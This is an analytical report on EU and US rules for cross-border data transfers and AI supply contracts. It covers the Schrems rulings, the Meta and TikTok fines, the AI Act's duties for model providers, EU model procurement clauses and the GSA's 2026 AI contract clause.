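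The importer's promise to challenge unlawful demands offered little protection against section 702, because demands under that section are generally lawful in the United States. The Court had found fault with the American statute, which no clause between two Meta companies could change. Technical measures could not easily help either, because Facebook needs readable data to run its service, much like the recipients in the Board's last two cases.

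The Maltese law firm GVZH adds that, according to the Irish regulator, both the American and the Irish company have to comply when the US government makes a section 702 request. If so, moving the servers to Europe would not by itself have put the data out of the US government's reach. The regulator also refused to let Meta use the GDPR's narrow exceptions to justify transfers on this scale.

The Irish regulator's draft of July 2022 proposed suspending Meta's transfers without fining the company. Research Live's *Meta fined €1.2bn by Irish Data Protection Commission* reports that the regulator thought anything beyond suspension would exceed what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary". Other European regulators disagreed, so the case went to the EDPB, which can settle such disputes with a binding decision.

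In April 2023 the Board told the Irish regulator to fine Meta. According to Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations*, it set the starting point at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. It also told the regulator to order Meta to stop its unlawful processing within six months, including the storage in the United States of data it had already transferred. The fine came to €1.2 billion, which the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) called the largest ever under the GDPR. The Board considered the breach very serious because Meta had systematically and continuously transferred a massive volume of data.

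Meta executives Nick Clegg and Jennifer Newstead complained that the Board's decision to overrule the Irish regulator raised serious questions. According to The Jakarta Post's *Meta hit with record 1.2 billion euro fine over EU data rules* (2023), they also argued that no country had done more than the United States to align with European rules, while transfers to China went largely unchallenged. The complaint about China was reasonable at the time, although the Irish regulator's 2025 order against TikTok later weakened it.

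### The third agreement with the United States

By the time of the fine, the American government had already begun to change its rules. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which addressed both of the Court's objections. It required intelligence agencies to collect data only where necessary and proportionate to a recognised intelligence priority. It also provided for a Data Protection Review Court, which can hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance and give the agencies binding orders.

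In July 2023, the Commission relied on these changes to adopt the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, the adequacy decision that Uber later used. The FTC again enforces the companies' promises. The framework was adopted before Meta's six months had run out, which gave Meta another legal route for its transfers. Companies that never joined the framework also benefit, because the order's limits and complaints procedure cover European data sent under standard contractual clauses, and exporters can count them in their transfer impact assessments.

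Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected the whole claim in September 2025. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe appealed and was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026. By then more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework.

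On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause. The same day, noyb argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework had lost its basis. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC as an independent body. It also points out that the review court is part of the Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order, which a president can change at any time. Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way.

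In July the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework. At a conference in November, US and EU officials defended it. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect from the ruling, because the FTC can still enforce the promises companies make. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and that it did not affect the GDPR's other transfer tools. Klingvall said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

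The disagreement over the FTC is about whether a regulator has to be independent of the president or only has to do its job. Schrems I gives some support to each side. It accepted self-certification on condition that someone effectively supervised the companies, and Greenstein can argue that the FTC still does. But the Court also treated the independence of European regulators as essential, and it requires equivalent protection abroad.

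The officials' reply is less convincing about the review court. The ombudsperson failed in Schrems II partly because nothing protected the office-holder from dismissal. The review court is stronger because it can bind the agencies, but it is also an executive body. If presidents have a constitutional power to remove the heads of such bodies, its judges may lose their protection from dismissal. The General Court accepted the review court's independence nine months before the Supreme Court ruled.

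Klingvall's point about the other transfer tools is right about the FTC, because European regulators and courts enforce the standard clauses. But if a president withdrew Executive Order 14086, exporters using the clauses would lose its protection, as would members of the framework, and would return to the position they were in after Schrems II.

Duball reports that Schrems was preparing a new challenge based on *Slaughter*, but had not yet filed it. In *Schrems I* the Court held that when it reviews an adequacy decision, it must consider events since the Commission adopted the decision. A new case could therefore let the Court consider *Slaughter*.

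### The case against the Schrems judgments

Critics say that the EU holds other countries to a stricter standard than its own members. The treaty rule on national security let the Court review American surveillance but leaves member states a good deal of freedom. If a French agency taps a cable itself, without ordering a company to help, EU data protection law generally does not apply. Yet the Court assessed similar surveillance by American agencies under Executive Order 12333.

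The double standard is real, but smaller than it first appears. The Court took the test it used in Schrems I from its own 2014 judgment striking down an EU law on the retention of phone and internet records. In October 2020 it also ruled that EU law applies when a member state makes telecoms companies pass data to its intelligence agencies. Direct surveillance by a member state must still comply with its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, although other courts enforce those.

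Another criticism is that the judgments ignore actual risk. The Irish commissioner first turned Schrems away for lack of evidence that anyone had read his data. The Court held that this did not matter, and that rights can be breached without any harm to the person. That makes sense for a fundamental right, particularly against secret programmes whose targets seldom learn about them, but it fits ordinary transfers poorly. The NSA is unlikely to care about a Dutch company's payroll, and a rule that treats those records like Facebook messages can impose large costs for little gain in privacy. The Board's final recommendations largely accept this argument, as long as the exporter can document it. Facebook could hardly have used it, since Snowden's documents had linked the company to the surveillance.

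DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, also argued that companies might find the test in the Board's draft completely impossible to meet. Even a service with end-to-end encryption has to leave some information readable, such as internet addresses and connection records. The association claimed that, on a strict reading, even the Board's five successful cases would fail. DIGITALEUROPE is an industry lobby, and the Board did loosen the final version. But the Board still holds that no technical measure works for services that need readable data, so the exporter must either prove that the foreign law will not touch its data or stop sending it.

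Proving that is a lot to ask of a small firm. The Commission has a large legal staff and direct access to the American government, yet the Court has twice struck down its decisions on the United States. The Court still expects a payroll department in Utrecht to assess the surveillance law of India or Vietnam for itself, often with help from an importer that wants the contract.

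## What did regulators find when they checked transfer promises?

In April 2025, after an inquiry of more than three years, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded that TikTok, despite its legal resources, could not show that its contracts protected European users' data in China. The DPC supervises TikTok because the company has its main European establishment in Ireland.

### Remote access from China

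TikTok, a short-video app, belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the DPC learned during its ordinary supervision that employees in China could open data stored in other countries. This led it to open an inquiry on its own initiative on 14 September 2021. It examined transfers from 29 July 2020 to 17 May 2023, the day it gave TikTok its provisional findings.

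TikTok told the Data Protection Commission that it kept no European users' data on servers in China. The servers were in Singapore and the United States, but staff of ByteDance companies in China accessed the data remotely. EU law treats this remote access as a transfer because people in China are reading the data. TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses (SCCs) for these transfers and added supplementary measures.

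China has no EU adequacy decision, so TikTok had to assess Chinese law itself. It considered laws on terrorism, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and national intelligence, among others, and concluded that parts of Chinese law prevented protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. After Schrems II, an exporter that reaches this conclusion must either add enough protection to make up for the foreign law or stop sending the data.

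TikTok said it had added enough safeguards. It read Chinese law as allowing the authorities to demand only data stored inside China. It said European data was stored elsewhere and that employees in China could see it only through secure, authorised access. TikTok therefore argued that the problematic Chinese laws did not apply to the data and that the clauses worked as intended.

The DPC replied that remote access meant Chinese computers were processing the data, wherever the servers were. TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice protected data processed that way. Without that assessment, it could not choose suitable safeguards or know whether the ones it had chosen were enough.

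The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and another €45 million because its October 2021 privacy policy did not name China or explain that staff there could open data stored in Singapore and the United States. TikTok corrected the policy in December 2022. Users can hardly enforce their rights as third-party beneficiaries of the clauses if they don't know that their data goes abroad.

On 2 May 2025, the Data Protection Commission announced that TikTok had six months from the end of the appeal period to comply or suspend the transfers. No other European regulator objected to the draft decision, whereas the Facebook case had needed a binding decision from the EDPB.

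### Who has to prove what

The DPC's central finding was that TikTok failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection for European users' data. It fined TikTok for being unable to show that its safeguards worked, and did not have to show that a Chinese official had ever looked at the data.

The DPC puts the burden on the exporter because, under SCCs, nobody else has judged whether the promises can be kept.

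TikTok argued in court that Schrems II required an exporter only to satisfy itself that the protection was adequate. Ireland's High Court thought this would be unworkable, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The court relied on the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies. It reasoned that if the law requires an assessment, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment", and that a regulator may check whether the assessment proves what the company claims. The regulator can find against an exporter because of a gap in its reasoning, without studying the foreign law itself.

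If the regulator had to prove that Chinese authorities had accessed the data, it would need evidence of what intelligence agencies do in secret, and a company could defend almost any transfer by pointing out that such evidence is missing. That is a reason to accept a fine as large as €485 million for a poor assessment, even though nobody has proved that any harm followed. TikTok also had little ground to complain, because it had identified the dangerous laws itself. The rule is harsher on small exporters, who have to meet the same test without TikTok's budget.

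A buyer of AI could put the burden of proof on the provider in the same way. If a provider promises the German bank that it tests its models properly, the bank has to prove a breach using records that only the provider holds. If the provider promises to *demonstrate* proper testing, a missing or unconvincing report is itself a breach. The bank would still lack the DPC's power to demand documents and impose fines.

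### The data on Chinese servers

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok said it did not store European data in China. In April 2025, the month of the decision, it told the DPC that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that a limited amount of European data had been on servers in China, and it said it had since deleted the data. By April the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other European regulators.

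The Data Protection Commission expressed "deep concern" about the inaccurate information. Its decision covered only remote access, and on 4 July 2025 it opened a second inquiry into the storage.

TikTok had said that Chinese authorities could demand only data stored in China. Even if that is true, the discovery undermines the territoriality argument, because some of the data was stored there.

TikTok's mistake about where its data was also exposes a weakness in the inquiry. For more than three years the DPC relied on TikTok's description of its own systems, and it learned of the mistake from TikTok. The company may well have been honest, since it reported the problem itself. But an honest exporter that is wrong about where its data is will sign clauses, write assessments and answer regulators on a false basis. An AI provider could make the same kind of mistake when it sincerely promises to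 run a customer's requests only in certain countries, or to keep model weights on certain machines.

### The appeal

TikTok appealed on 27 May 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. The judge noted in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2025) that the appeal automatically suspended payment of the fines under Irish law. TikTok had to ask the court for a stay of the order to stop the transfers.

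The High Court granted TikTok a stay on 13 November 2025. It compared what TikTok would lose if it stopped the transfers and later won with what users would lose if the transfers continued and TikTok later lost. Irish Legal News' *High Court* quotes Mulcahy's view that TikTok's evidence of loss was "robust", whereas "the possibility of harm to fundamental rights is far from certain". The DPC appealed, and on 30 April 2026 the Supreme Court left the stay in place. Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ reported that the judges gave weight to the short time left before the High Court would rule on the main case.

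The DPC fined TikTok because the company had to demonstrate that the data was protected and had left doubt about Chinese access. The same doubt helped TikTok when it asked for a stay, because the court weighed an uncertain harm to users against strong evidence that suspending the transfers would do the company serious and irreparable harm. Courts commonly weigh interim requests this way, and the stay came with conditions. But the Court of Justice relied on stopping transfers as a remedy when it upheld the clauses, and an exporter with large sums at stake can postpone that remedy.

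The High Court gave its main judgment on 3 June 2026. It rejected most of TikTok's eleven grounds of appeal and upheld both findings of infringement, but found that the DPC had made two mistakes. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted. It had also dismissed, without giving reasons, the idea that Project Clover, TikTok's programme for protecting European data, might justify a milder order. Project Clover includes pseudonymisation, which replaces details that identify a person.

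The court held that these mistakes did not affect the findings but could have affected the corrective orders, so it cancelled the orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. The distinction is sensible because the infringement findings depended on what TikTok had shown by May 2023, while newer safeguards and legal advice are relevant to an order to stop, which applies to the future.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, reported that the ruling left the fine standing and allowed TikTok to keep moving data while the DPC reconsidered. The report was premature about the fine, because the High Court had not yet decided TikTok's appeal against it. The court gave a second judgment on 30 June, and on 29 July it referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice about Article 83 of the GDPR, which governs fines. Newman (2026), in *TikTok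 to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, explains that the Irish court will use the answers to decide the appeal against the €530 million fine.

At the end of June the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). By then TikTok had lost the legal argument, but no order required it to stop the transfers and it did not yet have to pay.

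Companies usually pay DPC fines late in Ireland, where a court must confirm a fine before the company owes it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) puts the DPC's fines at about €4.5 billion, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent. Large fines can still influence companies before they pay, because investors notice them and lawyers cite them. But a company that can delay payment for years in court faces a smaller penalty than the headline figure.

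### Microsoft and the European Commission

The European Commission, which wrote the standard clauses, has also failed a check of its own contracts. EU institutions follow a separate data protection law, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces it. In May 2021 the EDPS began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

In March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had broken several rules. Its contract with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect and for which purposes. It had also failed to ensure essentially equivalent protection for data that left the EEA. The EDPS gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to fix the problems and to suspend data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors in countries without an adequacy decision. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in the EU's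 General Court.

In July 2025 the EDPS closed its enforcement case and announced that the Commission now complied. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and required Microsoft to follow its documented instructions. It had also limited transfers to named recipients and stated the purpose of each transfer. Under the revised contract, only EU or member state law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about an official demand for data processed in the EEA.

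A contract can deliver the first two repairs. An auditor can compare a list of data, purposes and recipients with what the software does, whereas a vague purpose is almost impossible to breach. The third repair is weaker because an American court could order Microsoft to keep a demand secret. Microsoft would then have to break either the order or the contract, and the Commission might never find out which.

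The case suggests that a very large supplier will rewrite its terms when a regulator threatens the sale. But the Commission was an unusually strong buyer because it negotiates software licences for other EU institutions. A hospital or a medium-sized bank could not expect the same attention from Microsoft. The regulator pressured the customer, which had to get better terms or lose the service. The default ban on transfers similarly gives an exporter a reason to insist on the clauses.

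### How many exporters do what they signed?

The evidence on ordinary exporters is thin. Existing surveys mostly count how many companies use SCCs. They don't measure how many exporters have written a serious transfer impact assessment, or how many have ever used their right to audit an importer. No regulator appears to publish either figure. Exporters don't file their assessments, so regulators have no register to sample from.

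After complaints from noyb, Sweden's data protection authority examined how four companies used Google Analytics, a tool that measures website traffic. The companies were the telecoms operator Tele2, the retailers CDON and Coop, and the newspaper Dagens Industri. All four relied on SCCs to send visitors' data to Google in the United States. In 2023 the authority found that none of them had added enough technical protection. It fined Tele2 12 million kronor and CDON 300,000 kronor, but did not fine Coop or Dagens Industri, which had done more to protect the data. Tele2 had already stopped using the tool, and the authority ordered the other three to stop.

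All four companies failed, but this is weak evidence about exporters in general. noyb chose its targets because it expected them to fail, and all four used the same American service while the United States had no adequacy decision. The companies could not have fixed the problem by managing their supplier better, because the problem was American surveillance law.

In a broader exercise, 22 European authorities looked at around 100 public bodies that used cloud services. The EDPB published the results in January 2023. Public bodies struggled to negotiate with the large providers. The Board advised them to find out which transfers their provider made, negotiate jointly with other public bodies, and check that they could exercise their audit rights in practice. The advice suggests that many had not done these things, although the authorities did not pick the bodies at random and looked at much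 more than transfers.

Independent certification could supply some of the missing checks. Stalla-Bourdillon (2024) points out in *Relational Trustworthiness for Cross-Border Data Flows* that certification involves an outside assessment of the importer, and recommends combining it with standard contractual clauses (SCCs).

### Years from start to outcome

| Case | Start | Regulator's decision | What followed |
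|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, transfers to the United States | Complaint, June 2013 | May 2023 | A new adequacy decision in July 2023 gave Meta another legal route |
| Google Analytics in Sweden | Complaints, August 2020 | Mid-2023 | Three companies had to stop using the tool |
| European Commission, Microsoft 365 | Investigation, May 2021 | March 2024 | Case closed in July 2025 after contract changes |
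| TikTok, transfers to China | Inquiry, September 2021 | April 2025 | Orders sent back in June 2026, questions on the fine referred in July |

The regulators took between almost three and almost ten years to reach a decision. Facebook's case was exceptional because it went to the EU's highest court twice before the decision. In the others, roughly three years passed before anyone told the exporter to change anything. TikTok's appeal had added more than a year by the time the court cancelled the orders.

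Some of this time protects the companies, since TikTok had a right to answer the provisional findings and the High Court did find mistakes in the DPC's reasoning. But the transfers continued for most of that period, and a later ruling cannot undo access to any data already read in China. The delay would be worse for AI contracts, because a provider may replace its model several times before a regulator finishes examining the first one.

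## Which AI duties do laws and public buyers already push through contracts?

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's default ban on transfers, so a European firm can buy a foreign model without getting the seller to sign an official text. The Act instead regulates many foreign companies directly, and it requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to sign agreements with its suppliers. Public buyers add their own duties, and a European Commission initiative has published model clauses for them to use. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole US federal government, put an AI clause into effect.

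### Foreign model providers under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as the large language models that integrators build on, can do many different tasks. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when someone uses the output in the EU. It exempts military, defence and national security uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text with the changes that EU legislators made in July 2026.

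A US company that sells model access to a French integrator therefore has duties under EU law even if their contract doesn't mention them. A compute vendor generally has no such duties, because Article 2 lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors, among others, but not companies that only rent out computers. The Gulf operator in the German bank's supply chain therefore takes on duties from the Act only if its customer writes them into their contract.

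Under Article 53(1)(b), model providers must give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The minimum content is mostly descriptive and includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers may protect their trade secrets.

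They must also document how they tested the model and what they found, but that file is for regulators. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask to see it. An integrator could argue that it needs some test results to understand a model's limitations, but the minimum list does not include any, so the integrator will probably have to negotiate for them.

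Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a model provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps its documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, but the reporting duty depends on the representative being willing to report its own client and lose the work. Standard contractual clauses (SCCs) have the same weakness when they rely on an importer to warn its customer.

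Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

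The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to test a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine.

A provider does not have to write the documentation or appoint a representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

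### The agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the Act's main rule on contracts within the supply chain. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must set out the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, so under the Act the French integrator is the "provider" of the bank's credit tool, and the US model company is its supplier.

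The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added AI models to the list of supplies. It also introduced fines for breaking the rule, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the lower of the two as the limit for small and medium-sized firms. According to a law firm's briefing, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the changes to Article 25 were in none of the institutions' negotiating positions and first appeared in the final compromise.

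Article 25(4) requires both companies to sign an agreement. A model company that refuses breaks the law, which gives the integrator a stronger argument than a request alone. But the Act lets the two companies decide what the agreement says. They could sign a page that points to public documentation and a support address, and a regulator would then have to show that the integrator needed more.

The rule also does not make the supplier pass anything on to its own suppliers. Compute vendors may also escape the new fines, which apply to "providers and operators", because the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only rents out computers.

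The open-source exception in Article 25(4) covers third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, but not those that publish general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires the Chinese developer of an open-weight model to have a written agreement with a French firm it may never have heard of. Yet Article 53 excuses the same developer from writing documentation for integrators if its release is open enough. The download licence might count as the agreement, but most licences promise no information or help.

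The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements. The Act sets no deadline, and it is not clear whether the Office has issued any. The provision mentions only contracts for tools, services, components and processes. The July amendment added AI models to the duty to sign but not to this list, so official terms might not cover contracts for AI models, where integrators most need help.

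Article 25(2) covers firms that turn an ordinary AI product into a high-risk one, such as a bank that starts scoring loan applicants with a general chatbot. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot company must help it. Since the amendment, that help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. However, the chatbot company does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms of use can do this, so a cautious company has good reason to include one.

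### Which duties apply now

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. Legislators postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
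| Documentation for integrators (Article 53) | Model provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Representative in the EU (Article 54) | Model provider outside the EU | 2 August 2025 |
| Evaluation, incident reports and security (Article 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Written agreement (Article 25(4)) | Maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
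| Logs, monitoring and suspension (Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The same two dates |

Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026.

The rules don't apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they start, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. If the integrator has lawfully sold one copy of its credit tool before the rules start, it can keep selling the same version without a written agreement. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The postponement therefore gives companies a reason to launch before the rules start and to delay significant redesigns.

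### Model clauses for European public buyers

In March 2025 the Public Buyers Community, a European Commission initiative, published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes a version for high-risk systems and a light version for other systems that still need transparency or an explanation of individual decisions. Both are voluntary.

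Both versions cover risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, who owns the data and who pays for certain losses. They also require immediate correction of faults and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Only the high-risk version requires a quality management system, a formal check before delivery that the system meets the rules, an entry in a public register and detailed audit terms. The high-risk version largely follows what the AI Act will require, so a buyer can have these duties in its contract before December 2027.

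The model clauses lack most of the features that give SCCs their force:

| Feature | SCCs | EU model clauses for buying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to sign | The law bans the transfer without a safeguard | The buyer has to insist |
| Wording | Fixed, apart from set options | Buyers can choose and change clauses |
| Rights for outsiders | People can enforce many terms about their own data | None that Wall reports |
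| Regulator | Can fine the exporter or stop the transfer | None for the clauses themselves |
| Duty to stop | The exporter must suspend the transfer | The supplier must correct faults at once |
| Audit | The exporter can audit a processor | Detailed terms only in the high-risk version |
| Suppliers further up the chain | A processor must pass its duties on | No flow-down that Wall reports |

The AI Act will fill some of these gaps for high-risk systems. Authorities will be able to fine suppliers that break the law, regardless of the contract's terms. Article 26 will require deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed creates a risk.

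Suppliers of systems outside the high-risk category can object that they have no reason to accept the clauses. The law requires much less of them, so running a risk management process for the whole contract would be an extra cost they bear for one customer. Wall lends some support to this objection, writing that even the light version may often be "overkill". Neither a spam filter nor a tool that drafts marketing copy without personal data needs it.

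The objection is weaker if a public body writes the clauses into a tender, because sellers must then accept them to win the sale. It is stronger if a small town wants an ordinary software subscription that thousands of other customers buy on standard terms. Wall thinks the clauses are quickly becoming a reference for private companies too, but gives no figures on how many buyers use them.

### The American clause

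GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, explains that it applies when the government buys a large language model, chatbot, AI agent or similar product. The language model must be a material feature of the product and must handle Government Data. Government Data means everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates under the contract, as the law firm Alston & Bird explained of the June draft. The clause does not apply if a contractor uses a model only in its internal systems.

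The contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes Government Data for the contract. The final text defines a subcontractor as a supplier at any level that processes, transmits or handles this data, so the clause can carry duties several steps up the supply chain, further than Article 25(4) does.

The clause also has requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Contractors need not pass these on for two kinds of open technology:

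- an Open-LLM Component, which is free and open-source software that anyone may study, change and share;
- a Fully Open Model, whose parameters, code and training data are all open to public inspection.

GSA separately defines an Open-Weight Model as one with public parameters but no public training code or data. Many of the best-known open models, including the leading Chinese ones, fit this definition and do not clearly qualify for the relief.

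The contractor must use its best efforts to check and oversee its subcontractors. It must tell the government official in charge of the contract about a material violation within 72 hours. It can show compliance through flow-down terms, attestations by subcontractors and records of its own checks. If compliance depends on how the government sets up the product, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and the technical means.

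This test is less demanding than the one Ireland's regulator applied to TikTok, although a company must demonstrate compliance under both. Signed statements can protect a careful contractor from blame, but they do little to reveal when a subcontractor is wrong about its own systems, as TikTok was.

The clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including terms of service that users accept with a click. This helps because providers reserve the right to change or withdraw their services at will. But because of privity, the override works only between the government and its contractor. A contractor whose model supplier refuses the government's terms is left with conflicting obligations to the two.

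### How the clause changed

GSA's March 2026 draft went much further. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered AI in general and allowed only "American AI Systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States. Eyre, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Government*, list other terms:

- The contractor answered for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even indirectly, although the draft did not formally require flow-down.
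- It had to report suspected incidents to the US cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the evidence for 90 days.
- Before replacing a model, it had to give the government access to the old and new versions together, for 30 days in the case of a major version.
- The government could run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, and suspend a system that failed.
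- Vendors could not refuse to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies.

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links the draft clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had resisted letting the military use its model for "all lawful purposes".

Contractors' lawyers objected to making contractors liable for companies up the supply chain. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* pointed out that these companies have no contract with the government and that contractors usually cannot see how the companies train their models. It argued that independent verification would be impractical. This is a fair description of the accountability horizon. It is also a reason to make model companies disclose more, though a contractor cannot achieve that alone.

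Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* argued that the draft's "American AI" rule, which bans foreign components, would exclude almost every AI product if read strictly, including those of the American companies it was meant to favour. For example, a US company might develop a model using training data labelled by workers in Kenya, software from laboratories around the world and chips made in Taiwan. The firm also noted that models often refuse questions they cannot answer reliably, so a ban on refusals could conflict with the draft's demand for truthful answers.

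On 17 June, GSA published a revised draft, retitled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", which now covered only language models that process Government Data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that flow-down became mandatory through the whole supply chain, with duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. In return, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, contractors got two recognised ways to protect themselves: passing the terms on or obtaining attestations. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further concessions, including trade secret protection, a cap on what a contractor pays when the government has to remove a system, and a chance to fix a breach before termination.

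The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower government licence and the move from a ban on foreign AI to risk-based screening. But PSC (2026) still called it unworkable to pass contract requirements down to developers of open-weight models, and asked for a phased start.

The final text partly addresses the first complaint. A developer that only publishes weights handles no Government Data, so it does not seem to be a subcontractor. The final version also dropped the June draft's four separate roles. The start was fairly abrupt, since Wiley reported the final wording only six days before it took effect. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. Ramsden and Loring (2026) had expected existing vendors to get 60 days to accept, which would run until early January 2027 if counted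 from that date. GSA used a procedure that let it adopt the clause before formal rulemaking, so the text may change again.

### Little about dangerous capabilities

Most of the duties in the American clause protect data by limiting who can handle the government's information and what vendors may do with it. Others, prominent in the March draft, concern political neutrality. The draft required contractors to supply a neutral, nonpartisan tool that did not favour "ideological dogmas", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The neutrality duties stem from an executive order of July 2025 and guidance that followed in December. The EU clauses focus more on accuracy, fairness to individuals and fundamental rights.

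These are reasonable things for a buyer to want, but they barely address dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Article 55 of the AI Act is the main provision that covers such capabilities, through its duties on systemic risk. These duties apply directly to the model provider, which reports to the AI Office. The article doesn't require the provider to promise its customers anything or share its test results with them.

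The March draft of the American clause would have given contractors seven days to disclose a change that weakened a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affected lawful use or performance. It would also have let the government run its own safety tests, which an agency could have used to look for dangerous capabilities.

Many model companies prevent misuse through policies about what their models will refuse to do. The same draft would have weakened this safeguard by stopping companies from applying discretionary policies to the government. An agency that defends against biological attacks may have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, but the draft did not limit this term to such agencies.

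Public buyers mostly write contracts about risks to themselves. An agency suffers if a vendor leaks its data or a chatbot gives its staff wrong answers, but it loses nothing under its contract if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital abroad. SCCs deal with a similar mismatch by giving rights to the people whose data companies transfer. An equivalent for dangerous capabilities would be hard to write because nobody can name the victims in advance.

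### The German bank under both regimes

Today the AI Act gives the bank very little to rely on. The French integrator can demand the basic documentation from the US model company, at least if the model came out after 2 August 2025. The bank has no right to see any documents those two companies exchange. If the model has systemic risk, the US company must also secure the model's infrastructure, which gives the company a legal reason to demand security from the Gulf operator through a flow-down clause, though the Act doesn't require one.

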